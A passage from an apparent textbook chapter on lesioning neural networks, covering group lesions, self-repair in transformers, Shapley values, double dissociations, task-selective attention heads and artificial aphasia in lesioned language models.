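Lesioning a single block of MambaVision, the image classifier that Kousar and Zia compared with size-matched nulls, did very little damage, but lesioning all blocks of one type together did far more. The table gives the results for the smallest model, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Blocks lesioned | Sum of six single lesions | All six together | Ratio | Ratio for aligned nulls |
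|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba mixers | 1.06 | 3.90 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Attention mixers | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

Across the three sizes of the model, removing a group of blocks did between 3.7 and 8.4 times as much damage as the single lesions added together. The blocks may be covering for one another, but damage can also compound when they share no information, because two unrelated disturbances can together push the right class out of first place even if each is too small to do so alone.

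Applying scrambled disturbances of the same size to all six blocks at once shows how much compounding to expect from this alone. The first version of this control shuffled each block separately, which was too lenient. The real disturbances partly point in the same direction, so they add up in the residual stream, and separate shuffles destroy that alignment. Kousar and Zia therefore ran an aligned null, which uses one shuffle for all the blocks of a stage to preserve the angles between their disturbances.

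Damage from the aligned nulls compounded more than damage from the independent ones in the small and medium models, but much less than damage from the real lesions. Across all three sizes, the aligned nulls did 1.4 to 2.5 times the damage of the corresponding single nulls. In the smallest model, removing all the attention mixers did 12.8 points more damage than the aligned null, and removing all the Mamba mixers did 2.1 points more. More than half of the group damage therefore depended on what the blocks compute, and single lesions had shown almost none of this dependence.

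Nine of the 66 possible pairs, however, did significantly more damage together than separately. All nine consisted of two blocks of the same type, and seven were direct neighbours. For the four strongest pairs, the extra damage was 0.49 to 2.16 points. Independent nulls produced almost none of it, but aligned nulls produced 0.40 to 1.32 points. Only the pair made up of the first two attention mixers had significantly more extra damage than its aligned null, by 0.84 points. For the other three pairs, the extra damage is no evidence that the blocks share a function, since any two aligned disturbances of that size would have done about the same.

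Lesioning one block at a time can also hide how much one part of a block's function matters. A Mamba mixer adjusts how it scans to suit each image. Fixing these adjustments at their averages in one mixer lowered performance by at most 0.23 points, but fixing them in all six lowered it by 1.14, about one and a half times the sum of the individual drops. To check that the intervention worked, Kousar and Zia applied the same code to a small Mamba language model that had to repeat a random sequence, a task that depends on these adjustments. Its copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero. Such a positive control is useful whenever a degradation curve is flat, because an ineffective lesion would also produce a flat curve.

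Group lesions also need a control for general damage. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a 12-layer language model in which a quarter of each feed-forward layer's parameters went to units that compute graded versions of "A and B" and "A and not B". Silencing these logic units in every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), whereas the increases from silencing them one layer at a time summed to about 3.5. But silencing an equally large random set of ordinary units in every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the group effect was not specific to the logic units.

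### The Hydra effect and its successors

In the examples so far, the surviving units can keep working as before. In transformers, later components also change what they do after a lesion, which is called self-repair. Researchers measure it by comparing the total damage with the lesioned component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to a token's logit when nothing else changes. We might expect silencing a component to lower the logit by at least this much, since later layers also lose an input.

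In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that lesioning a layer often lowered the logit of the model's favoured token by much less than the layer had directly contributed. They lesioned each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in turn, replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured the effect on 1,209 factual prompts. After they lesioned one attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the favoured token's logit than before. They named this effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. Both changes were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

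This model learned such backups without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for them. An earlier suggestion was that networks learn backups because dropout forces them to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that would hide a lesion. In the first, a later component supplies the missing value when an earlier one fails. In the second, a later component always cancels the earlier one's output, so removing that output makes no difference.

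Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from prompts about facts to ordinary text. They define the amount of self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If lesioning a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and larger than the direct effect on another, so that the lesion improved the prediction.

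Part of the repair came from normalisation, which scales up the rest of the residual stream when removing a head shortens it. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this offset roughly 30% of the head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough guide. Zeroing changed the stream's length more than the other replacements did, which is another reason to repeat a flat result with mean ablation.

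Another part of the repair came from a few neurons in the feed-forward layers. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Silencing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head examined closely, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens.

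In this example, 0.3x correctly measures how much the network needs the head, but it understates what the head itself contributes, which is x. To separate the two, the experimenter can repeat the lesion with every later component, including the normalisation factor, held at its value in the intact network. If the damage is much larger in this second run, later components offset part of it in the first.

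### Repair or a released counterweight?

Comparing only the intact network with the lesioned one doesn't show whether a later unit is a backup that becomes active after the lesion or was counteracting the lesioned unit and stopped. In both cases, the later unit contributes more after the lesion than before. Ahmad and colleagues separated the two by changing the signal gradually. On their dose scale, λ = +1 leaves a unit as it was, 0 removes the signal that distinguishes true from false, and −1 reverses it.

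In each of four language models, researchers found one or two core neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict on whether a statement is true or false. They set these neurons to a series of doses. At each dose, they measured the contribution E of a later unit by swapping its activation for the one it has on the opposite statement and recording how much of the preference disappeared. The unit supports the correct verdict if E is positive and opposes it if E is negative.

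An emergency backup should contribute a constant amount until the core's signal becomes too weak, and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core's signal is absent, and γ is the strength and direction of its response to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a relay if γ is positive and a counterweight if it is negative. For a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −2, E is −1.5 in the intact network, +0.5 when the signal is gone and +2.5 when it is reversed. The unit's response to the core is the same in all three cases, even though the unit appears to start compensating when the signal is lost.

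Of the 81 later directions tested, mostly single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, typically to within 9% of a direction's full range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. Some researchers had earlier described heads in this group as backups that take over when the main heads fail.

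γ also tended to be larger in magnitude for units whose read weights aligned with the direction the core neuron writes to, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. An experimenter could therefore use the weights to identify likely counterweights before running any lesion. These correlations are weaker evidence for the law than they seem, because the same alignment predicted a unit's contribution in the intact network about equally well.

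The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and zeroing can easily produce a dose outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues established the law mainly for verdicts read at a single token. They also chose the 81 directions for output weights that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks in general.

A straight line also doesn't rule out backups in the ordinary sense. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact network and 1 when the core's signal is gone, as a backup should. The experiment is evidence against a hidden switch that only a lesion can trigger. This makes self-repair easier to study, since a few moderate doses should reveal the response without driving the network into an unnatural state.

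### Features spread across many units

A lesion can also miss because the feature doesn't belong to particular units. Imagine a hundred neurons that each add 0.1 to the residual stream along the same direction, giving the feature a total strength of 10. Silencing one of them leaves 9.9. Even a module of ten such neurons, completely silenced, leaves 9, and later layers may hardly react. To remove the feature itself, the experimenter has to remove the direction:

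z′ = z − (z·u)u

Let z be the layer's output and u a vector of length 1 along the feature's direction. If z = (5, 5) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then z·u = 7, and subtracting the component along u gives z′ = z − (z·u)u = (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). z′ has no component along u, regardless of how many units contributed to that component in z.

In the model with logic units, Oskin compared silencing a unit with removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output. One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words such as names. Silencing it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Removing its direction raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did, and the extra loss was 1.6 times as large at function words as elsewhere. Removing the direction of another unit, which marked sentence boundaries, raised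 the loss 228 times as much as removing a random direction did, and the extra loss was 4.2 times as large in the expected places as elsewhere.

These ratios somewhat overstate the effect, because the random control disturbs the output less. In an output with 768 entries, a random direction carries on average only 1/768 of the squared length, so removing one changes very little. The model was also small, with 125 million parameters, and had an unusual design. But the contrast between silencing the unit and removing its direction doesn't depend on the random control, and we should expect it when many units carry the same feature.

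Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are better units to lesion than many researchers had thought. For years, many considered them the wrong units because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that people can describe concisely what neurons do and predict when they will fire. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes much of the earlier confusion to the design of one old image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

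In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and a Gospel writer, but it adds "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Silencing a neuron is therefore less likely to disturb an unrelated function on the same input than researchers once feared.

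Silencing a neuron that is easy to interpret can do little damage. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a hundred feed-forward neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. It is therefore better to silence such neurons as a group. If silencing a large group still does little damage but removing the feature's direction does a lot, the module is missing some of the units that carry the feature.

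### Lesions that undo each other

Adding a second lesion can even reduce the damage. In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats then ignored objects on the opposite side of their visual field. They began responding to those objects again after he also damaged the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct gaze, on the other side of the brain. The usual explanation is that each colliculus inhibits the other, and that the first lesion had upset the balance between them. The first lesion alone would have suggested that cats can't notice those objects without the lost cortex.

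Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network*, looked for such interactions in a network that played a classic arcade game and was small enough to lesion exhaustively. They lesioned its units and connections singly and in combination. Single lesions gave a biased picture of each element's contribution, and combined lesions revealed important details that single lesions had missed.

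Researchers use the Shapley value to summarize the results of many combined lesions as one number per unit. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. If all units start silent and are switched on one at a time, a unit's contribution is how much the score rises when it is switched on. Its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible orders.

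Suppose units A and B each hold a copy of the subject's number, and unit C passes it to the output. The network scores 40 points above chance if C and at least one of A and B work, and at chance otherwise.

| Order of switching on | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 0 | 0 |
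| C, B, A | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 6.7 | 6.7 | 26.7 |

Single lesions of the intact network would give 0 for A, 0 for B and 40 for C, so the copies, A and B, would look useless. Both copies have positive Shapley values, and the Shapley values always add up to the total damage from silencing everything, which is 40 points here.

Shapley values can also be negative, as in a simplified version of Sprague's experiment. The score is 0 when B is working and A is silent, and 40 otherwise. If both units start silent and A is switched on first, neither unit changes the score. If B is switched on first, the score drops by 40, and A then restores it. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of +20 for A and −20 for B. Lesioning A alone would suggest that A produces the whole ability, when A only prevents B from suppressing it.

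Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of working units. A module with n units has 2ⁿ combinations, so three units require 8 scores and twenty require more than a million. For larger modules, the experimenter can estimate the values from the random-order sweeps already used for the degradation curve, provided that each step silences only one unit. The drop in score at each step is credited to the unit silenced at that step, and averaging a unit's drops over many orders estimates its Shapley value. In the tone network with ten equal units, silencing any one unit in the intact module does not lower the score, yet each unit has a Shapley value of about 4 points. In the network that depends on unit 7, that unit has a value of 40 points and the others have values of 0. The Shapley values therefore distinguish the two encodings, even though both mean curves decline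 gradually.

However, most of the scores come from networks with many units missing, where activations may be far from any that occurred in training. The values also depend on what replaces the missing units, and averaging over all orders hides which units interact. A low value such as A's could mean that the unit is one of two copies or that it makes a small contribution of its own, and only lesioning A and B together would show which. A unit can also have a positive value without being necessary. A's value is 6.7 points, but removing A alone from the intact network does not lower the score.

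## One lesion, several tasks: selective deficits and artificial aphasia

If a lesion lowers a network's arithmetic score, the network needs the silenced units for arithmetic, but it may need them just as much for every other task. To claim that a module is specialized for arithmetic, the experimenter has to show that the lesion spares a second task.

The choice of comparison tasks matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes an attention head near the start of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing it lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points on average but hardly changed the average for two language tasks, swearing and rhyming (+0.3). With only those two tasks for comparison, the researchers could have mistaken it for a head specialized for mathematics. But coding scores also fell by 63.4 points, and the average of four general benchmarks fell by 37.9. On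 mathematics problems, the lesioned model often kept repeating one sentence of its reasoning.

### Single and double dissociations

A lesion that damages one task much more than another produces a single dissociation. A difference in difficulty between the tasks is enough to cause one. If arithmetic and another task use the same units, but arithmetic needs more of them to work, any lesion of those units will harm arithmetic first, even though none of them is specific to arithmetic.

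A second lesion with the opposite effect makes this explanation much less likely, and the two lesions together form a double dissociation. Bullinaria gives a classic example of two patients with brain damage. KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones.

For networks, an idealised double dissociation looks like this:

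| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Network with lesion 1 | 40% | 90% |
| Network with lesion 2 | 90% | 40% |

Within rows, the first network does better at task B than at task A, and the second does better at A than at B. Within columns, the second network does better than the first at task A and worse at task B. Some published double dissociations show only the reversal within rows, which is much weaker evidence.

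### From two deficits to two modules

Neuropsychologists have traditionally inferred separate modules from such pairs. For KT and WB, these would be a module that looks up whole words and another that applies spelling rules. For two lesions of a network, the inference rests on five premises:

1. Each lesion really does harm one task more than the other, and the difference is not due to chance, a ceiling or a floor.
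2. The tasks differ in the function under study, and not also in their format or the kind of answer they require.
3. Different amounts of damage to one shared set of units could not produce both deficits.
4. The lesioned network does the spared task in the same way as the intact network, without switching to a backup.
5. If two tasks depend to different degrees on different parts of a network, each task has its own module.

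Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives simple counterexamples to the last two. Suppose two tasks share 1,000 units and each also needs one unit of its own. Silencing either of these extra units abolishes one task and leaves the other intact. The result is a perfect double dissociation between tasks that share 99.9% of their units. Chater compares this to allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another prawns but not peanuts, even though people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods.

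Backups can produce the same pattern even when both tasks normally use all the same parts. For example, people usually stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. Self-repair in a transformer might likewise work for one task but not another.

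### Curves that cross

Two tasks that depend on a single resource can also seem to dissociate, because their degradation curves can cross. Suppose every unit in a large module contributes to both tasks. As in Bullinaria's networks, an item is answered correctly as long as the units' total contribution to it stays above 2.2. Silencing a random fraction f of the units leaves 1 − f of each total. In task A, every item starts with a total of 5. In task B, half the items start with 3 and the other half with 20. The table gives the normalised scores.

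| Lesion fraction f | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

At f = 0.4, task A's totals have shrunk to 3, which is still enough, but the weaker items in task B have shrunk to 1.8 and fail. At f = 0.6, task A's totals have shrunk to 2, so all its items fail, but the stronger items in task B still have totals of 8. An experimenter who tested one network at each fraction would find that the smaller lesion spares task A and the larger one spares task B, although both silence random units in the same module.

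Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. Comparing the two networks on each task reveals it. If both tasks depend on a single resource and losing more units never helps, the network with the larger lesion can't do better than the other on either task. A double dissociation rules out this artefact because, when the networks are compared within each column, each does better than the other on one task.

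Trained networks produce such crossings too. Bullinaria, in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, describes a network with 100 hidden units trained on regular items, which followed a rule, and irregular ones. Some items appeared 20 times as often in training as others. After light damage, the network did better on frequent irregular items than on rare regular ones, but heavier damage reversed that order.

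A full sweep on both tasks makes a crossing visible and allows a further check, which *State-trace analysis* (Yeates, Wills and colleagues, 2014) applied to a connectionist network. The experimenter plots the score on one task against the score on the other, with one point per lesion. If one resource explains all the results, the points should lie on a single path along which neither score rises as the other falls. In the example above, the path runs from (100, 100) through (100, 50) and (0, 50) to (0, 0). If lesions of two modules follow clearly different paths, differences in the amount of damage to one resource can't explain the results.

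### Do double dissociations require modules?

Two 1995 studies of lesioned networks seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* found double dissociations in networks without conventional modules, while Bullinaria and Chater found that double dissociations disappeared once a distributed network was large enough.

Plaut's network read words by converting their spelling into a pattern of meaning features. Recurrent connections to a group of "clean-up" units then corrected errors in that pattern. Removing connections from the spelling units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones. Two patients show a similar contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

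McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, explain how this happens. The concrete words had more meaning features, so the network used the recurrent connections more effectively for them and depended less on the direct path from spelling. Both paths helped with both kinds of word, but to different degrees, so it would have been wrong to infer separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

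Bullinaria and Chater's networks had a single hidden layer and no separate paths. In small networks, removing a few units could harm either regular or irregular items more, because one unit's contribution could outweigh that of all the others combined. As the number of hidden units grew, the cases in which regular items suffered more disappeared, leaving a single dissociation in which regular items survived more damage than irregular ones.

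The two results are compatible because Plaut lesioned two locations with different roles, whereas every part of a large single-layer network has much the same role. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether Plaut's two locations should count as modules. The double dissociation shows that the locations contribute differently to the two kinds of word, but not that each location handles only one kind.

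Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, note that random damage to either set of connections in Plaut's model could produce either deficit, which makes the result less clear-cut. The hidden and clean-up layers had only 10 units each, so some of this variation may be the kind that Bullinaria and Chater found in small networks.

Bullinaria later found an exception to the 1995 conclusion. A network with 100 hidden units learned 200 regular and 20 irregular items, with the irregular ones appearing about 30 times as often. Removing hidden units and removing connections both produced crossing curves, but the curves fell at different rates. With the right amount of each kind of damage, the network showed a full double dissociation, including the reversal within columns, even though it was fully distributed. The effect required a careful balance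 between frequency and regularity, so it is unlikely to explain most double dissociations, but it is still a good reason to use the same kind of lesion on both modules.

McClelland and Lupyan give a more extreme example of how different kinds of damage can mislead. They trained one kind of network to form past tenses. With 80% of its connections missing from the start, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. When they instead hid the regular ending in 60% of the training examples, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. The same single system produced opposite deficits because the missing connections limited its capacity, while the hidden endings removed information about the rule. Both changes affected how the network learned, so neither was a lesion of a trained network.

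### Attention heads for mathematics

*Compressed Sensing* reports some of the clearest selective deficits in language models. To find attention heads that matter for a task, the researchers silenced random sets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's effect. The regression favours solutions in which most effects are zero, so about 100 measurements were enough for a model with 1,024 heads.

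Silencing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) by 40.6 points, but its average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the drops were 60.5 points and 1.0 point. Silencing just two of the five Llama heads lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points.

Silencing the heads chosen on GSM8K also harmed plain arithmetic, and silencing those chosen on arithmetic lowered GSM8K scores by 37.2 points. The answer format is unlikely to explain these losses. GSM8K requires a written solution, while the arithmetic test and the general benchmarks are multiple choice, and of these only the arithmetic scores fell sharply.

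Selective deficits appeared for other abilities too. In the same Llama model, silencing five heads chosen for swearing lowered the swearing score by 80 points and the general average by 0.5. Silencing five heads chosen for writing code lowered the coding score by only 11.7 points and the general average by 0.7. Each of these results is a single dissociation from the general benchmarks. Showing a double dissociation between mathematics and coding, for example, would require measuring how silencing each set of heads affects the other task.

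The researchers excluded heads that affected many tasks before choosing the top five. Silencing one of the excluded heads lowered the mathematics score by 81.3 points. Excluding them is reasonable when looking for selective heads, but the result then shows only that such heads exist, not that mathematics depends mainly on them. The model also performed poorly when the researchers kept the selected heads and silenced most of the others, so the selected heads were necessary but far from sufficient.

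Question format did matter in smaller models. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers looked for heads needed to answer questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Silencing a single head reduced accuracy on these questions to chance while largely preserving the average score on three general benchmarks. The loss was not specific to hazardous knowledge, however. Accuracy also fell to chance on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with a very similar question format, so the head probably helps the model answer questions in that format. A control task should therefore share the main task's format but differ in the ability under study.

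### Are circuits specific to their task?

A circuit is a set of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether circuits are specific to one task, using five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic, completing two-name sentences and answering science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect, then kept the components that made this top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They zeroed this circuit and tested the model on 200 new prompts.

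They summarised the results as a specificity gap:

gap for task A = damage to A from lesioning A's circuit − average damage to A from lesioning the other tasks' circuits

If lesioning the addition circuit lowers addition performance by 40 points and lesioning the other five circuits lowers it by 10 points on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap near zero can mean either that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the other circuits do, or that every lesion reduces performance to the floor, so the separate drops should be reported with the gap.

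| Units in the circuit | Gap, first attribution method | Gap, second attribution method |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single feed-forward neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large components were therefore barely specific, even though lesioning them usually did more damage than lesioning random components of the same kinds. They also overlapped heavily across tasks. With the first method, two tasks' circuits shared an average of 56% of their combined components. Neuron circuits hardly overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

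This is consistent with the evidence for mathematics heads, because the large-component circuits included many whole feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons that serve many tasks, so silencing it is likely to harm all of them. The search for mathematics heads left feed-forward blocks intact and excluded heads with broad effects.

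For most tasks, silencing only the components that the task's circuit did not share with another task's circuit did at least as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself. Addition was an exception even among the large components. When the researchers silenced only its unshared components, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits had a different weakness. With the first method, a task's circuit typically included only 3.9% of the neurons that ranked highly for a given prompt, compared with 88.6% for circuits of large components. A neuron lesion can therefore be selective while missing most of what the model uses on any one prompt. Silencing the neuron circuit for two-name sentences left accuracy on that task unchanged, so the circuit was not necessary for the task.

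### Lesions that target a type of aphasia

Several studies from 2026 test whether lesioned language models make the same kinds of errors as people with aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak with effort and in broken grammar but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. In a convincing pair of artificial lesions, one would harm grammar more than meaning and the other would do the reverse.

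Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to produce both types. They used an ordinary language model, OLMo, and a related mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, in which each layer sends a token to 8 of its 64 feed-forward blocks, or experts. They trained copies of each model on speech from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the units by how much they contributed to this training. They then lesioned the top 0.5% to 2% of units from each ranking in the original models.

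A text version of a clinical aphasia test scored each model from 0 to 100, and anything below 93.8 counted as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even slight damage could push them below the cut-off. Lesioning the top-ranked units lowered the score more than lesioning the same number of random units, and larger lesions did more damage. This is good evidence that the top-ranked units matter for language.

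The lesion results are weak evidence for two types of aphasia, because the main outcome is a single score for overall severity. A Broca lesion and a Wernicke lesion that both lower this score could be doing the same damage. In OLMo, the two curves converged as the lesions grew. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion did more harm than the Broca lesion, but this is a difference in severity rather than a dissociation. The aphasia test has separate parts for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, and plotting a curve for each part would test the claim much better.

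Wang and colleagues also ran a classifier on text from the copies trained on patients' speech, and it labeled 80 to 95% of outputs as the intended type of aphasia. This check did not cover the lesioned models, for which they give only example answers to one question, "How are you today?" OLMoE with a Broca lesion gave only minimal answers, and OLMo with a Wernicke lesion answered, "You are not an AI model." These examples fit the two types of aphasia but are too few to establish a pattern.

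### Comparing whole profiles of symptoms

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* describes a broader experiment that did not target a particular diagnosis. The researchers made 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion damaged one of seven weight matrices in one layer at 25, 50, 75 or 100% severity, and the intact models served as a fifth severity level. Another language model then checked the outputs for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or missing function words.

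Damaging attention layers produced a different symptom profile from damaging feed-forward layers. The difference was small on average (3.73 percentage points when combined over all symptoms) but grew to 8.05 points when the lesion removed a whole matrix. In two models, it also persisted between lesions that changed the next-word probabilities by similar amounts, so a difference in overall damage is unlikely to explain it.

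The eight symptoms that differed most between lesion types were all more frequent after feed-forward lesions, so this is not a double dissociation. Only two of these differences, in unclear meaning and false starts, were significant after correction for multiple tests.

Symptoms seemed to separate more clearly by layer depth. Several grammatical symptoms peaked after lesions in the earliest layers, while false starts and other fluency problems peaked about 60% of the way through the models. But the researchers scaled each symptom to its own maximum, so a peak doesn't show how common the symptom was. Fluency symptoms occurred in only 1.4% of outputs on average, so their peaks may depend on relatively few texts.

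To compare the models with people, the researchers applied the same scoring to 6,000 texts from a database of aphasic speech, including 1,000 from people without aphasia. The table shows the average frequency of a symptom in each category.

| Category | Human texts | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% |
| Speech sounds | 4.4% | 0.2% |
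| Other (repetition, stock phrases, going off topic) | 15.1% | 32.3% |

The rates in the first four rows are low partly because many lesions did little damage. But even among outputs with at least one symptom, the models' symptoms fell mainly into the "other" category, while human symptoms were spread over meaning, grammar and fluency. In a smaller set of texts, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classic aphasia syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model samples.

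The excess of repetition is less certain because it depends on the method used to select each word. In the main experiment, the models always produced the most probable next word, which encourages loops. In one model, loops after one feed-forward lesion disappeared when the researchers sampled words at random and penalised repetition. When they allowed for differences between models and between collections of human texts, the 95% interval included zero for the "other" category but not for the remaining four.

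Larger models were also harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions of single layers produced no detectable symptoms, but lesioning several layers together did. Removing 25% of one kind of feed-forward weight caused repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for the same damage to one kind of attention weight. Symptom profiles from small models may therefore not apply to larger ones.

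### Searching for a lesion that fits a diagnosis

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direct search for lesions that produce a chosen diagnosis. The researchers first trained a classifier to distinguish Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder types of aphasia grouped together, healthy speech, and the garbled text of a broken model. The last category is needed because a model that only repeats itself can otherwise be classified as aphasic.

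The search silences attention heads in three steps:

1. Silence each head alone and rank the heads by the probability of the target diagnosis that the classifier assigns to the model's answer.
2. Silence heads together, adding them in this order, until the probability exceeds 50%.
3. Restore every head that the lesion can do without while staying above 50%.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, which covered 11 models, two storytelling or instruction tasks and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's or Wernicke's). Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers to these tasks, so the texts did resemble aphasic speech.

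The diagnosis almost never held for other prompts. Lesions that produced Broca-like or Wernicke-like answers on the original task did so in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts. They still did general damage, though. Across all 54 successful lesions, the models typically got 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 before the lesion. The search had found heads that matter for language, but the type of aphasia was specific to the original answer.

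The heads give little reason to expect two separate deficits. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as expected by chance. When silencing a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. The study nevertheless concludes that it isolated circuits for distinct language functions. The results support the weaker claim that the models need these heads to produce normal language.

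In the same study, the researchers produced a more general effect by adding a direction to the residual stream instead of silencing heads. They calculated the direction from the difference between the model's activations on patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts. They chose the layer and strength on one task and tested the result on six new prompts. At least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers with the Broca direction and in 13 of 77 with the Wernicke direction. At least one recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 9 of the 76 answers with the Broca direction and in 44 of the 77 with the Wernicke direction. This is a double dissociation on new data, but it comes from adding activity, so it doesn't show that any unit is necessary.

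### What many attempts do to the evidence

A search can find a lesion that produces the target pattern even if no part of the network has the function in question. If a random lesion has a 1% chance of producing that pattern, the chance of at least one match is 39% with 50 independent lesions and 99% with 500. In a model with 1,024 heads, the first step of the diagnosis search alone tries 1,024 lesions, and the later steps build on the closest matches.

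Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, show that double dissociations are easy to find when many lesions are tried. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 lesions, each removing a random 3% of its connections. Most lesions did moderate damage to both regular and irregular words, but some left irregular nouns much better preserved than regular verbs, and others did the reverse. All the lesions were the same size and were made in the same network, and Juola and Plunkett attribute the dissociations to the tails of a bell curve.

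Part of that spread comes from the small number of irregular nouns. The intact network got only 20 of them right, so each one accounted for 5% of the intact score. Larger test sets would reduce this noise but not the real differences between random lesions. If an experimenter reported only the two most extreme of the 1,065 lesions, readers would see a convincing double dissociation.

Picking the best match also inflated the results in Yang and colleagues' picture-naming experiment. A match found by searching shows only that the network can produce a certain pattern of errors. To show that the silenced units have a particular function, the experimenter has to keep the same lesion and test the network on new prompts, preferably from several tasks.

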